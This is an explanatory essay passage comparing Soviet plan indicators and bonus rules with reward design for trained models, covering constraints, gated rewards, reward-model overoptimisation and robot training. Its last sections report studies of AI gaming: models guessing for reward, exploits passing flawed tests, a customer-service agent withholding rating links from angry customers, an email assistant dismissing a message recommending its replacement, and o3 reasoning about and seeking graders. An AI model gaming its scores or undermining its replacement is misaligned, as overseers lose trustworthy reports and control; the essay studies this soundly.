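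The comparison with defence plants doesn't show how much the inspectors contributed. The armed forces had first claim on good materials, skilled workers and money, so their suppliers might have made better goods even with ordinary inspectors. Civilian plants under State Acceptance often had to make acceptable products from unacceptable parts. Some of their inspectors began to check incoming supplies, as the military did. The government also planned to extend the scheme to another 727 enterprises in January 1988, nearly half of them suppliers to plants already covered. The CIA thought this could create pockets of better quality, but warned that suppliers might simply send their shoddy goods to enterprises outside the scheme.

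## Setting limits instead of adding rewards

A constraint sets a limit, and a model gets no extra reward for doing better than that limit. State Acceptance worked the same way for televisions. An inspector either passed a set or refused it, so the factory gained nothing by making one far better than the standard.

A penalty also discourages a behavior, but unlike a limit, it still lets the model gain from doing more whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. Suppose a model answers questions by searching a library and earns a reward of 4√x for x searches. The developer wants about four searches per question and deducts 1 point for each. The model then does best with exactly four, because a fifth would add only 0.94 points before the deduction. If the developer switches to harder questions, where the reward for searching doubles to 8√x, the model makes 16 searches under the same penalty.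 The developer has to raise the penalty to 2 points to get back to four, whereas a limit of four would have worked for both kinds of question.

### How training enforces a limit

The constrained problem is:

maximise expected reward, while expected cost ≤ limit

The cost is whatever the developer wants to restrict, such as the number of searches, and "expected" means on average over the model's answers. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Training often handles this by turning it back into a weighted sum whose weight keeps changing:

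training reward = reward − multiplier × (cost − limit)

The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, a simple rule updates it:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier can't go below zero. If the model breaks the limit, the multiplier rises and the cost hurts more. If the model is inside the limit, the multiplier falls and the reward counts for relatively more. For the easier questions, with a starting multiplier of 0.5 and a step size of 0.05, this gives:

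| Round | Multiplier | Searches per question | Compared with the limit of 4 | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16.0 | 12.0 over | +0.60 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 3.3 | 0.7 under | −0.03 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 3.5 | 0.5 under | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 3.7 | 0.3 under | −0.02 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 4.0 | Equal | 0 |

The multiplier settles at 1, the penalty that the developer previously had to guess. On the harder questions it would settle at 2.

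The table assumes that the model adapts fully between updates. In real training, the model and the multiplier change together, and the multiplier can overshoot or adjust too late. With a step size of 0.3, the first update would take the multiplier to 4.1, and the model would almost stop searching. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the multiplier fell to zero only after an easy behaviour had taken over, and their Qwen models never recovered.

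A limit on average cost allows violations up to that limit. If a model earns more reward by breaking a rule and the limit permits violations in 5 per cent of answers, the policy with the highest reward breaks the rule in 5 per cent of answers. The limit also doesn't distinguish small violations from disastrous ones unless the disastrous ones have a higher cost.

### Capping reward models

Limits can also guard against overoptimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to find the score at which overoptimisation begins, which they call the proxy point, and to keep each reward from rising past it.

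They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its words matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and variety. When the model trained on either reward alone, this estimate rose and then fell. The best stopping point for the two rewards together differed from the points found separately, because the rewards were correlated.

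Moskovitz and colleagues then compared several ways of using these points:

| Version | What training tries to increase | Limit on each reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Both rewards | None | Lower quality, and less stable in longer training |
| Cap | Both rewards | At most the proxy point | Lower quality than the floor or target, and unstable |
| Floor | Closeness to the original model | At least the proxy point | Good |
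| Target | Closeness to the original model | Exactly the proxy point | Best by a small margin |

The plain cap is the most obvious version, but it involves both raising a score and holding it down, which Moskovitz and colleagues believe made training unstable. The two better versions maximised something else instead. In the target version, the multiplier could also become negative, which pushed a score back down when it went too high. The floor version had no such correction, and its intent score drifted past its proxy point.

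The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10 per cent too low, quality rose sooner but levelled off at a lower value. When they were 10 per cent too high, training went past the point where the rewards were useful, and quality suffered.

To set a threshold, a developer needs some access to the true objective, which developers often lack. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same quality measure to choose the thresholds and to judge the results, so it wasn't fully held out. The comparison with the weighted sum is still reasonable, since they also chose its weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. But no person rated the conversations, and the test was narrow because it used a small model with two rewards.

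The standard mathematical guarantee for this kind of training covers the average of all the policies produced along the way, not the final one that a developer would use. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), which maximises one main objective and sets minimums for the others, offers a proof of convergence for the final policy. That would make a limit more dependable without making the score behind it more accurate.

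A later comparison suggests that the score is the bigger problem. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against much smaller reward models. They tested several methods, including the constrained training of Moskovitz and colleagues. It held the small reward model's score near the threshold, but the true score kept changing, and they found the training unstable.

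This can happen because answers of very different quality can have the same score. Suppose the cap is 5 and a good answer scores 5. A bad answer worth only 2 also scores 5 if the reward model overrates it by 3. Training can replace good answers with bad ones like this without exceeding the cap.

Dai and colleagues got better results by restricting which answers the model could give instead of how high they could score. Their method lowers the estimated value of any word that would be very unlikely at that point in the reward model's training data. Some evidence suggests that this is the right place for a restriction. The small reward model picked the better of two answers 75.9 per cent of the time when they contained only words that the data supported, but only 58.1 per cent of the time when they contained unsupported words, which is not much better than guessing. Their method reached the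 highest true score with all three sizes of reward model they tried.

A more common restriction penalises the model for drifting from its starting version. Dai and colleagues found that this prevented overoptimisation only while the model stayed fairly close to that version, whereas their method let it move further. Distance from the starting model is itself a proxy for where the reward model is reliable. However, their method addresses only errors on unfamiliar answers, so it would not prevent flattery if the comparisons favour it, because flattering words would then be well supported by the data.

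### Limits for walking robots

The most favourable evidence comes from robotics, where engineers often combine ten or more rewards to make a robot walk well. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) kept only three rewards: for following the commanded speed and direction, using little torque, and moving smoothly. It turned everything else into 11 limits. Some restrict how often an event can happen, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or any body part except a foot touching the ground. Others restrict an average, such as how fast the feet slip.

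They didn't use Lagrange multipliers, which they considered unstable and sensitive to their starting values. Instead, they added this term to the reward for each limit:

log(limit − cost) / 100

This term discourages further cost more strongly as the cost approaches the limit. The pressure is 1 / (100 × gap), where the gap is the limit minus the cost, so it rises from 0.01 at a gap of 1 to 10 at a gap of 0.001. The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, and an untrained robot usually starts above the limit. The method therefore loosens each broken limit to just above the robot's current cost and tightens it as the robot improves.

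Kim and colleagues trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot in simulation, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. All seven satisfied the limits, and the researchers had to adjust only one of the three reward weights and some size-dependent limits from robot to robot. Two of the robots also walked outdoors. In about 25 minutes of sensor readings from one of them, the joints exceeded their position, speed and torque limits less than 1 per cent of the time, within the 2.5 per cent allowed.

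Limits also transferred between robots better than rewards did. Kim and colleagues built a comparison system with 12 rewards and tuned it on a robot called Raibo. When they applied the system unchanged to a robot twice as heavy, that robot followed commands poorly and held its legs in odd positions, because the sizes of the rewards had changed with the body. The system with limits worked well on both robots.

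In a smaller demonstration, they started with a simulated robot that moved forward but bumped its body on the ground, slipped and had the wrong gait. They corrected these faults one at a time, first with penalties and then with limits:

| | Frequency of body contact | Foot slip (metres per second) | Gait error | Reward for forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
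| After nine rounds of adjusting penalties | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| After three rounds of adding limits | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

In the intermediate rounds, both methods produced something like displacement. Raising the penalty for body contact from 1 to 100 reduced contact from 0.21 to 0.02, but slipping more than doubled, from 0.96 to 2.10 metres per second. A limit on contact also increased slipping, from 1.10 to 1.44. The methods differed later, when a gait objective was added. With slipping limited to 0.1, adding the gait limit raised it from 0.05 to 0.09, which was still within the limit. The penalty method set no limit on slipping, and adding the gait reward raised it from 0.09 to 0.12.

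The count of nine rounds against three depends partly on how well the engineers guessed, since they raised the penalties in steps of a hundred. In the main comparison, on Raibo, the system with limits at first followed speed commands less accurately than the one with 12 rewards. It caught up only after Kim and colleagues changed the formula for the speed reward.

Systems can also use up whatever a limit allows. Kim and colleagues compared their own method with one that penalises a cost only when it exceeds its limit. The robot trained with that alternative ended exactly on the limit for joint positions, foot slip, unwanted body motion and symmetry, and sometimes broke a limit. Their own method, which still discourages costs somewhat within the limit, left a margin.

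Later work has applied constrained training to other robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), for example, uses it on Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on point feet. But robots are an unusually easy case. An engineer can often read a motor's safe speed from the robot's specifications, and a simulator provides the exact speed at every moment, so the robot can't make a fast joint register as slow. Kim and colleagues were trying to save engineers' time, so they didn't measure whether limits reduced gaming overall.

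### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested an environment built specifically to study specification gaming. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, where one square holds a bin and four are dirty. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and deliver it to the bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and this count is the proxy. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin.

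Osei then defined a cost for the two ways of fooling the sensor, which are covering dirt and still holding a unit when time runs out. Each unit of dirt ends up in one of four ways:

| What happens to the dirt | Gain in proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

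In every row, the gain in the proxy equals true reward plus cost, so the totals must match too:

proxy = true + cost

If a hard limit kept the cost at or below K, the true reward would be at least the proxy gain minus K. For example, if K were 1 and the sensor recorded three cleared squares, the robot must have delivered at least two units.

The robot trained on the sensor alone covered two units and delivered none, while the robot trained with the cost covered none and delivered two of the four. Both ended with a sensor reading of 23, so the reading did not reflect the difference.

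Osei achieved this with a penalty, in the sense used here, rather than a constraint, because training deducted a fixed 2 points for each unit of cost. A robot that covers dirt gains 1 point from the sensor and loses 2, so covering dirt now lowers its total. Osei leaves the version with an enforced limit, which would carry the guarantee, for future work. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot does any work, because a robot that stands still satisfies it with zero cost and zero true reward.

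A more basic difficulty is that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so a developer who can measure the cost can subtract it from the proxy and train on the true reward. The robot never received the true reward as a separate signal, but the cost supplied the information that the sensor lacked. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer knows every exploit and can detect it, which is rare outside a grid.

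Suppose the robot could also sweep dirt behind the bin, where the sensor would not detect it and no cost would apply. It could clear all four squares this way for a proxy gain of 4, a cost of 0 and a true reward of 0. The identity would then need another term for exploits that nobody has listed, and the guarantee would be off by the size of that term.

The improvement from 0 to 2 may have had other causes. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first robot never had. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards the first robot's level even with the penalty. The penalty probably stopped the covering, while the demonstrations taught the robot to deliver. Separating their effects would require a robot trained with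 demonstrations but no penalty.

The constrained robot wasn't free of gaming either. In Osei's totals, it has a cost of 1 with no covering, so it must have finished the episode holding a unit it had picked up but not delivered, although the paper describes its behaviour as free of abandonment. The figures for the first robot are also inconsistent. Both robots started from the same layout and ended at 23, but Osei reports proxy gains of 2 for the first and 3 for the second. The experiment used only one layout, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work on another.

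### Soviet limits on materials, wages and staff

Soviet planners used limits alongside their output targets. One was the wage fund, which limited an enterprise's total pay. The 1979 decree included ceilings on the number of employees among its targets, and these were introduced in 1980. Planners also set usage targets for 39 materials in 1976–1980, and the government introduced rules on savings and overruns in July 1981.

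The wage fund was probably the easiest of these limits to enforce, because the State Bank issued the cash for wages and could check each enterprise's withdrawals against its fund. The limit held, but directors did better by arguing for a larger fund, so the gaming moved to the negotiation that set it. Fedorenko complained of overstated wage plans.

A limit on materials is harder to check, because planners need to know how much metal a product requires, and the factory knows that best. Suppose a pump needs 90 kilograms of steel and the factory persuades planners to allow 100. The factory can then stay within the limit without saving any steel. If planners also reward savings, it can earn a bonus for the 10 kilograms it never needed. The reward turns the limit back into something to maximize, and gives the factory more reason to seek a high limit.

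The new rules introduced in 1981 suggest that the earlier usage targets hadn't worked well enough, though the government may simply have wanted larger savings. Honest savings were also risky because of the ratchet effect. A director who used less steel this year could expect a smaller allowance next year.

Even an accurate limit can forbid a worthwhile use. Suppose a pump made from 90 kilograms of steel lasts 8 years, while one made from 108 kilograms lasts 12. The lighter pump needs 11.25 kilograms of steel per year of service and the heavier one needs 9. A limit of 100 kilograms per pump rules out the heavier pump, even though it uses less steel per year. A charge for overruns would let the factory choose the heavier pump, but it would have little reason to do so unless its other indicators rewarded a longer life.

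The staff ceilings addressed directors' habit of keeping spare workers in reserve. But a ceiling counts an idle worker the same as a badly needed repair mechanic. A factory can also meet it by moving work to another employer. If 60 of a factory's 500 workers cast parts, it can buy the parts from another enterprise and report 440 workers. The country still needs as many workers as before, and the factory's gross output still includes the bought-in parts.

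It's unclear how often factories did this or how strictly ministries enforced the ceilings. Hewett judged the 1979 decree virtually stillborn, which suggests that enforcement was weak. The customers who ordered thicker steel pipe are a clearer case of evasion, as they probably did it to get more metal out of a ration set in metres.

### When a limit is harder to game

The 12-hour worker shows what a limit can do that a reward can't. The employer pays for √a and also wants some work on b. The inspector's score for b is √b if it is honest, or √b + 2√g if the worker can fake it by spending g hours impressing the inspector. The employer can pay for the score or simply require it to reach 2:

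| What the employer does with the inspector's score | True value if the score can't be faked | True value if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Pays for it | 4.90 | 2.83 |
| Requires at least 2 | 4.83 | 3.75 |

The limit does almost as well as the reward when the worker can't fake the score, and much better when the worker can, because the worker gains nothing from faking once the score reaches 2. Under the limit, the worker spends 0.64 hours impressing the inspector, compared with 8 hours when the employer pays for the score. In this example, even a limit on an easily faked score is slightly better than no second measure.

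This advantage depends on the employer wanting only a certain amount of b. Motor speed and joint load meet that condition because beyond a known level, more caution adds little. But people want answers to be as correct, and machines as useful, as possible, which is why Kim and colleagues still needed rewards to make their robots walk. A limit also protects only what it measures. The worker spends no time on c in any of these cases, just as a cap on a reward model's score doesn't protect qualities the score misses.

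The level of the required score also matters. An honest worker who spent all 12 hours on b could score only 3.46, so any higher requirement can be met only by faking. If the employer requires a score above about 5.8, the worker spends so much time on the inspector that true value falls below 3.46, and the employer would do better without the limit. Some plants under State Acceptance similarly had no honest way to meet the standard.

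## Paying for secondary goals only when the main one is met

With a gate, a model or factory earns credit for a secondary goal only if it has met the main one. Under a weighted sum, models learned to guess because short answers earned some reward even when they were wrong, and a gate removes that reward.

Li and colleagues call their version trust-anchored gating. With one main score and one secondary score, the formula is:

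reward = main × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ)

λ sets how much the secondary goal is worth, and dividing by 1 + λ keeps the highest possible reward at 1. The table compares the gate, with λ = 1, to two other rules:

| Answer | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Gate | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
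| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate multiplies the secondary scores by the main score, so a wrong answer scores 0. A large weight on correctness doesn't have this effect, because GRPO can still strongly reinforce a short answer when every answer in the group is wrong. With the gate, all those answers score 0, so the model doesn't learn to guess, though it also learns nothing else from that problem.

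The last column shows the minimum rule, which rewards an answer only if it meets every goal. The gate lies between this rule and training on correctness alone. If λ is 0, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whatever its length. As λ grows, the reward for a long correct answer shrinks towards 0.

### Why solving now pays better than guessing

In the earlier example, equal weights gave guessing a slightly higher reward than solving. With the gate, the average reward for solving is still 0.505, but the reward for guessing falls from 0.55 to 0.10.

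Li and colleagues' second theorem proves that, in this simplified setting, GRPO's average update eventually makes the model try to solve the problem every time instead of guessing, from any starting point and for any λ above 0. The theorem requires only that attempts to solve the problem sometimes succeed and that some answers fail to earn both rewards. It therefore covers very hard problems, where even weights of 0.9 and 0.1 can favour guessing.

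The theorem also assumes that a guess and a solution are equally likely to be both correct and short, which isn't always true. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is correct a quarter of the time and always short, so it earns 0.25 on average. A worked solution that is correct 40 per cent of the time but always long earns only 0.20 when λ is 1, so the gate favours guessing. Reducing λ to 0.25 raises the solution's average reward to 0.32, more than guessing earns, so a developer still has to set λ with some care.

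### Choosing the main goal

Developers usually know which goal matters most, but Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose it automatically. They train a separate copy of the model on each score for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, and choose the score whose copy moved least. The real training then begins from the starting model.

To measure the movement, they have each copy answer 256 new prompts. For every token it writes, they divide the probability the copy gave that token by the probability the starting model would have given it, then average the logarithms of these ratios. A token whose probability rose from 0.6 to 0.9 adds only 0.4 to the total, while one that rose from 0.001 to 0.9 adds 6.8. The measure is therefore sensitive to behaviour the starting model almost never showed, such as giving the same bare answer to every problem.

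In the main experiments, the copies trained on secondary scores moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the method chose correctness every time. It matters that the trained copy writes the text used to measure this change. When Li and colleagues used the starting model's text instead, the larger maths model appeared to have moved less when trained for brevity than when trained for correctness, because that text contained almost none of the new behaviour.

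Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't prove that a score is trustworthy. If a model already flatters users often, a reward for flattery might change it less than a reward for solving hard problems would. The method is better at detecting exploits that are new to the model than faults it already has.

### Results on mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues tested the gate with λ = 1 on the same tasks on which weighted sums had failed. The table shows the percentage of unseen problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts:

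| Model and secondary reward | Correctness only | Gate | Effect on the secondary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, short answers | 48.1 | 45.3 | Answers 33% shorter |
| 4B, short answers | 63.4 | 58.1 | Answers 44% shorter |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 48.1 | 49.4 | 3.3% negative, against 3.6% |
| 4B, negative answers | 63.4 | 63.2 | 4.1% negative, against 3.9% |
| 1.7B, fast programs | 32.5 | 35.5 | 307 milliseconds, against 359 |
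| 4B, fast programs | 59.3 | 59.5 | 434 milliseconds, against 486 |

With the gate, the useless reward for negative answers did almost no harm, and the reward for brevity helped. Of the larger model's answers, 33.2 per cent were both correct and short, compared with 11.8 per cent after correctness-only training and 20.7 per cent with equal weights. Even a developer who had no use for long answers would therefore prefer the gated model to one that guesses.

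Rewarding brevity reduced the share of problems the two models solved by 2.8 and 5.3 percentage points. Some problems may need more than the 200 tokens that counted as short, and the gate gives a long solution only half the reward of a short one. A smaller λ might reduce this loss but make answers longer.

The gain in speed was less clear for the smaller model. With the speed reward, its programs ran faster on average, but the share that were both correct and faster than a human-written solution fell from 10.3 to 9.9 per cent. The larger model's share rose from 16.4 to 21.5 per cent.

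The gate also worked on other models. With either secondary reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on maths stayed close to that of correctness-only training. Two Llama models trained with the reward for negative answers matched the accuracy of correctness-only training. When Li and colleagues rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the gated models wrote shorter answers but did not learn to make them negative.

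### Why the minimum rule failed

The minimum rule also gives no reward for a short wrong answer, yet with the brevity reward it reduced both models' answers to 9 tokens. The smaller model solved 14.2 per cent of the problems and the larger one 21.9 per cent. Before training, fewer than 1 per cent of their answers were both correct and short. A long correct solution received the same reward as nonsense, so the models had little to learn from except lucky guesses.

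When the secondary goal was a negative answer, a model could earn reward only on the roughly 5 per cent of problems whose correct answer was negative. The smaller model learned more slowly and reached 38.7 per cent accuracy. The larger one gave negative answers 76.1 per cent of the time and solved only 5.1 per cent of the problems. Every response scored 0 on problems whose correct answer was positive, so the reward did not discourage negative answers to them.

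The gate avoids this failure because it gives some reward for the main goal alone. A developer with two main goals can't just multiply their scores together, because that recreates the minimum rule for the pair. Li and colleagues leave tasks with several main goals, or with no goal that deserves priority, for future work.

The formula also protects the main goal less well when the main score can take intermediate values. Suppose a long answer scores 0.9 for quality and a short one scores 0.6. With λ = 1, the long answer earns 0.45 and the short one 0.6. The model can earn a higher reward by giving up quality for brevity, which the gate should prevent.

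### When the main measure is easy to game

Rewarding secondary goals only when the main one is met increases the incentive to game the measure of the main goal. If correctness and brevity are rewarded independently with equal weights, a model that fakes correctness raises the reward for a short wrong answer from 0.5 to 1. If brevity is rewarded only when the answer is judged correct, faking correctness raises the reward from 0 to 1.

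Suppose a model writes eight programs for a coding problem. Five fail the tests, two are honest but long solutions, and one is a short exploit that passes because the tests are flawed. If the reward depends on the tests alone, the exploit and the honest solutions each get an advantage of about 1.3. If the gate adds a brevity reward for programs that pass, the honest solutions each get 0.7 and the exploit gets 2.1, so training reinforces the exploit three times as strongly as an honest solution.

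Li and colleagues' experiments don't test this danger, because their main score came from known answers or from tests that they treated as correct. A developer whose main score comes from a reward model would have less protection, because answers that fool the reward model would count as meeting the main goal and earn every secondary reward as well.

### Soviet bonus conditions

Soviet managers' bonuses had gates too. From 1979, whether a manager was entitled to a bonus depended on producing key products in the planned physical quantities and making contracted deliveries, among other targets. A scheme with several such conditions approaches the minimum rule. If a factory has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of five independent conditions, it has only a 59 per cent chance of meeting all five. A manager who has missed one has no bonus to lose by neglecting the others.

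The condition on deliveries seems to have been weak in practice. Kletskiy (1985), in *Future Economic Mechanism Anticipated*, estimated that about 39 per cent of industrial enterprises missed their sales plans in 1983 when undelivered orders were counted against them. They failed to deliver goods worth more than 10 billion roubles. Many enterprises were making goods that no contract called for, and their managers still collected substantial bonuses.

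For the enterprise as a whole, the delivery rule was closer to a small penalty than a gate. In most branches, a 1 per cent shortfall in deliveries cut the incentive fund, from which the enterprise paid bonuses, by 1 per cent. That fund was 8 to 10 per cent of the wage fund, so the penalty was about a thousandth of the enterprise's spending on wages.

According to Hewett, one general reason strict rules weakened was that managers could support a reform in principle and then argue that their own enterprise deserved an exception. They made these arguments inside ministries and party offices, mostly out of public view, so it is hard to know how often a manager who failed a condition received a bonus anyway.

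### The 1984 experiment

On 1 January 1984, the government began an experiment that gave delivery contracts priority at more than 700 enterprises in five ministries. Hewett, writing that autumn, didn't expect major results, though he thought the emphasis on contracts might relieve some bottlenecks. The central authorities still judged ministries largely by their output of major products, so ministries had reason to press their factories for output. They could do this whatever the new rules rewarded, because they could dismiss managers, control their bonuses and grant or withhold favours.

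Lev Voronin, first deputy chairman of Gosplan, described the rules in an article translated in JPRS's *USSR Report* (1985), a US government collection of Soviet writing on the economy. More than half of bonus money now depended on meeting the delivery target. An enterprise that delivered everything on time also received 15 per cent more for its incentive fund, while each percentage point of shortfall cost it 3 per cent instead of 1. For a planned fund of 100,000 roubles, this gives:

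| Share of contracted deliveries made | Fund under the old penalty | Fund in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 115,000 |
| 99% | 99,000 | 97,000 |
| 98% | 98,000 | 94,000 |
| 95% | 95,000 | 85,000 |

The last percentage point was worth 18,000 roubles and each earlier one only 3,000. An enterprise just short of 100 per cent therefore had equally strong reasons to ship the missing goods, get a contract changed or have a doubtful delivery counted.

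Voronin compared deliveries in the first eight months of 1984 with the same months of 1983:

| Ministry | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy and transport machinery | 97% | 99.4% |
| Electrical equipment | 97% | 99% |
| Ukrainian food industry | 99.7% | 100% |
| Belorussian light industry | 99.1% | 100% |
| Lithuanian local industry | 99% | 100% |

All five improved, but the new rules may not explain all of the rise. According to Kletskiy, deliveries across industry as a whole had already risen from 97.1 per cent in 1982 to 98 per cent in 1983. The enterprises in the experiment also had more time to prepare their plans and agree contracts, and the state supply committee simplified some of their shipments. More preparation could have made contracts more realistic or let factories promise less, and the percentages would look the same either way.

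Reports from the republics give mixed evidence on whether factories neglected other goals. Four Estonian electrical plants all missed their delivery targets in every quarter of 1983. In 1984, two of them consistently met their delivery targets, but one of these, a cable plant, missed its target for reducing costs over the first ten months. An official at Estonia's planning committee complained that the experiment rewarded lower costs only weakly. But the other two plants missed both their delivery and cost targets, so the cable plant's result is only weak evidence that focusing on deliveries led factories to neglect costs.

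Costs fell elsewhere. Lithuania's local industry met its targets for both deliveries and costs, and participating enterprises in Georgia cut costs by 1.9 kopecks per rouble of output. The Georgian enterprises together sold 4.7 per cent more than planned, but five of the 15 missed their delivery targets, partly because materials and parts arrived late. These reports come from officials with an interest in the experiment's success. *A planned economy on the verge of modernization* (Kuznetsov, 2025) uses archives and memoirs to study heavy industry in the experiment and also finds contradictory results, including local gains in productivity.

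### What counted as a delivery

In Belorussian light industry, a factory could meet 100 per cent of its delivery target without giving buyers what they had ordered. In the first half of 1983, 29 enterprises missed their delivery targets, but a year later only one did. Kletskiy explains that the experiment counted deliveries by broad product group and ignored sizes, colours and the ages the clothes were meant for. If a shop ordered 1,000 pairs of children's shoes in ten sizes, a factory could send 1,000 pairs in two sizes and still fulfil the plan.

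In the first quarter of 1984, buyers refused to pay for 15.7 million roubles' worth of the industry's goods. Kletskiy links these refusals to details that the target left out. He gives no comparable figure for 1983, so the refusals don't show that the problem had grown. Shops also often rejected goods they had ordered, for a fine of only 5 per cent. It is unclear whether factories also had contracts rewritten to reach 100 per cent.

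Kletskiy still judged the scheme highly effective and wanted to extend it by adding sizes, colours and similar details to the target. That would make the main measure harder to satisfy with the wrong goods, much as better tests would make it harder for a model that writes code to pass with faulty programs.

A condition on wages had a different fault. An enterprise kept its full basic wage fund only if its productivity had grown as fast on average in 1980–1984 as in 1979–1983. The two periods share four years, so the rule in effect compared 1984 with 1979. A factory that had installed new machines in 1979 could fail in 1984 only because it installed none that year. During the experiment, the government added an exception for enterprises that reached the productivity level in their five-year plan.

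For 1985, planners gave some machinery enterprises a further target of cutting material costs per rouble of output by at least 1.5 per cent a year. Enterprises that met it would receive 10 per cent more for housing and social facilities. The target addressed a cost that the delivery condition left out, but a factory could meet it without reducing waste by switching to products that used less material per rouble of output.

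## How far a trained model resembles a Soviet manager

Using the Soviet record to predict how trained models will behave assumes that managers and models both respond to the score, that indicators caused the gaming in Soviet factories, and that managers and models adapt to new scoring in the same way. Only the first assumption is well supported, although managers and models respond to the score through different mechanisms.

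### Responding to the score

A model in training depends on its score more completely than a Soviet manager did. Bonuses were only part of a manager's earnings, and a manager might also care about the work, the law or the opinion of colleagues. In reinforcement learning, the only check on pursuing the reward is often a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

A Soviet director could read a new decree, see that thick pipe would satisfy it, and order thick pipe the same day. A model in training doesn't need to understand its reward, but it has to produce an exploit before the update can reinforce it. A flaw in the reward that a director would spot at once can do no harm in training if the model's answers never exploit it.

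Models that reason at length can also do what the director did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested finished models, so the scores in their tests no longer changed the models at all. Any gaming had to come from habit or from reading the task. Three of their settings come close to a manager studying the plan:

- A customer service agent decides when to share a link that lets the customer rate it. It games the rating if it withholds the link from an angry customer more often than from a friendly one.
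- An email assistant sorts a user's messages, one of which recommends replacing it with a better assistant. It games its task if it tells the user to ignore that message more often than a similar message about a different assistant.
- A model answering a multiple-choice question learns from the prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. It games the test if it picks that answer.

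After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, models more often mentioned facts that make gaming possible, for example, that they could score well without knowing what the task was. They may have thought about these facts more, or only written them down more often.

All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed slightly more often on the high setting than on the low one, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. But the two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it, and more reasoning made them less likely to log invalid sales. Deliberate calculation therefore explains only part of the gaming.

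OpenAI researchers tracked the same kind of reasoning through training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). Metagaming is their word for reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored when the task doesn't mention either. It became more common while OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the share of answers that mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stage of training included no such tests. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed was there. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming rose even where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

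Thinking about the score didn't always lead to gaming it. Over the same period, the rate of misbehaviour in the tests the researchers examined most closely rose and fell with no significant net change, and successful reward hacking in training stayed very rare.

### Whether indicators caused the Soviet gaming

The main rival explanation comes from Gertrude Schroeder, the economist who described the treadmill of reforms and wrote *Soviet economic "reform" decrees* (1983). On her account, no set of indicators could have worked, because prices carried little information, customers had little influence and suppliers didn't compete.

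Suppose a pump costs 100 roubles to make and planners set its price at 110, but the factory that receives it gets only 60 roubles' worth of use from it. A customer with a choice of suppliers would buy something else. But if the ministry assigns the supplier and the customer can't easily refuse, the pump counts as sold. It adds 110 roubles to gross output, 110 to sales and 10 to profit, even though making it wasted 40 roubles' worth of resources. All three indicators use the same misleading price, so planners learn nothing new about whether anyone needed the pump by adding sales and profit. Reward models built on the same base model have a similar weakness, because they can make the same mistakes.

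Hewett describes how the parts of this system reinforced each other. Prices reflected the cost of domestic production but not demand, so planners couldn't trust enterprises to choose their own products. They planned important goods in physical quantities and held ministries responsible for delivering them, so ministries needed managers who put quantity first. If planners paid a factory to improve quality or save energy while its ministry still had to deliver tonnes, the demands would conflict. Hewett therefore expected partial reforms to fail unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. Giving enterprises more freedom without flexible prices would misdirect resources, and the government would eventually have to take back control or reform further.

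The steel pipe case partly answers Schroeder. Changing the indicator from tonnes to metres changed what the works had reason to make, even though prices and competition stayed the same, so the indicator clearly mattered. But the incentive to waste metal only moved to the customers, probably because of rationing, which no indicator for the works could remove.

Indicators can cause gaming even without Soviet prices or shortages. The teacher who passed test answers to her students lived in South Carolina, and most goods in China sold at market prices when officials there concentrated their clean-up upstream of monitoring stations. Weitzman points out in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) that an American firm building an experimental nuclear reactor for the government can have reason to misstate its expected costs. China's target still appears to have reduced pollution, which suggests that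 an indicator can do good when it measures something real and the people being judged can't easily alter the readings.

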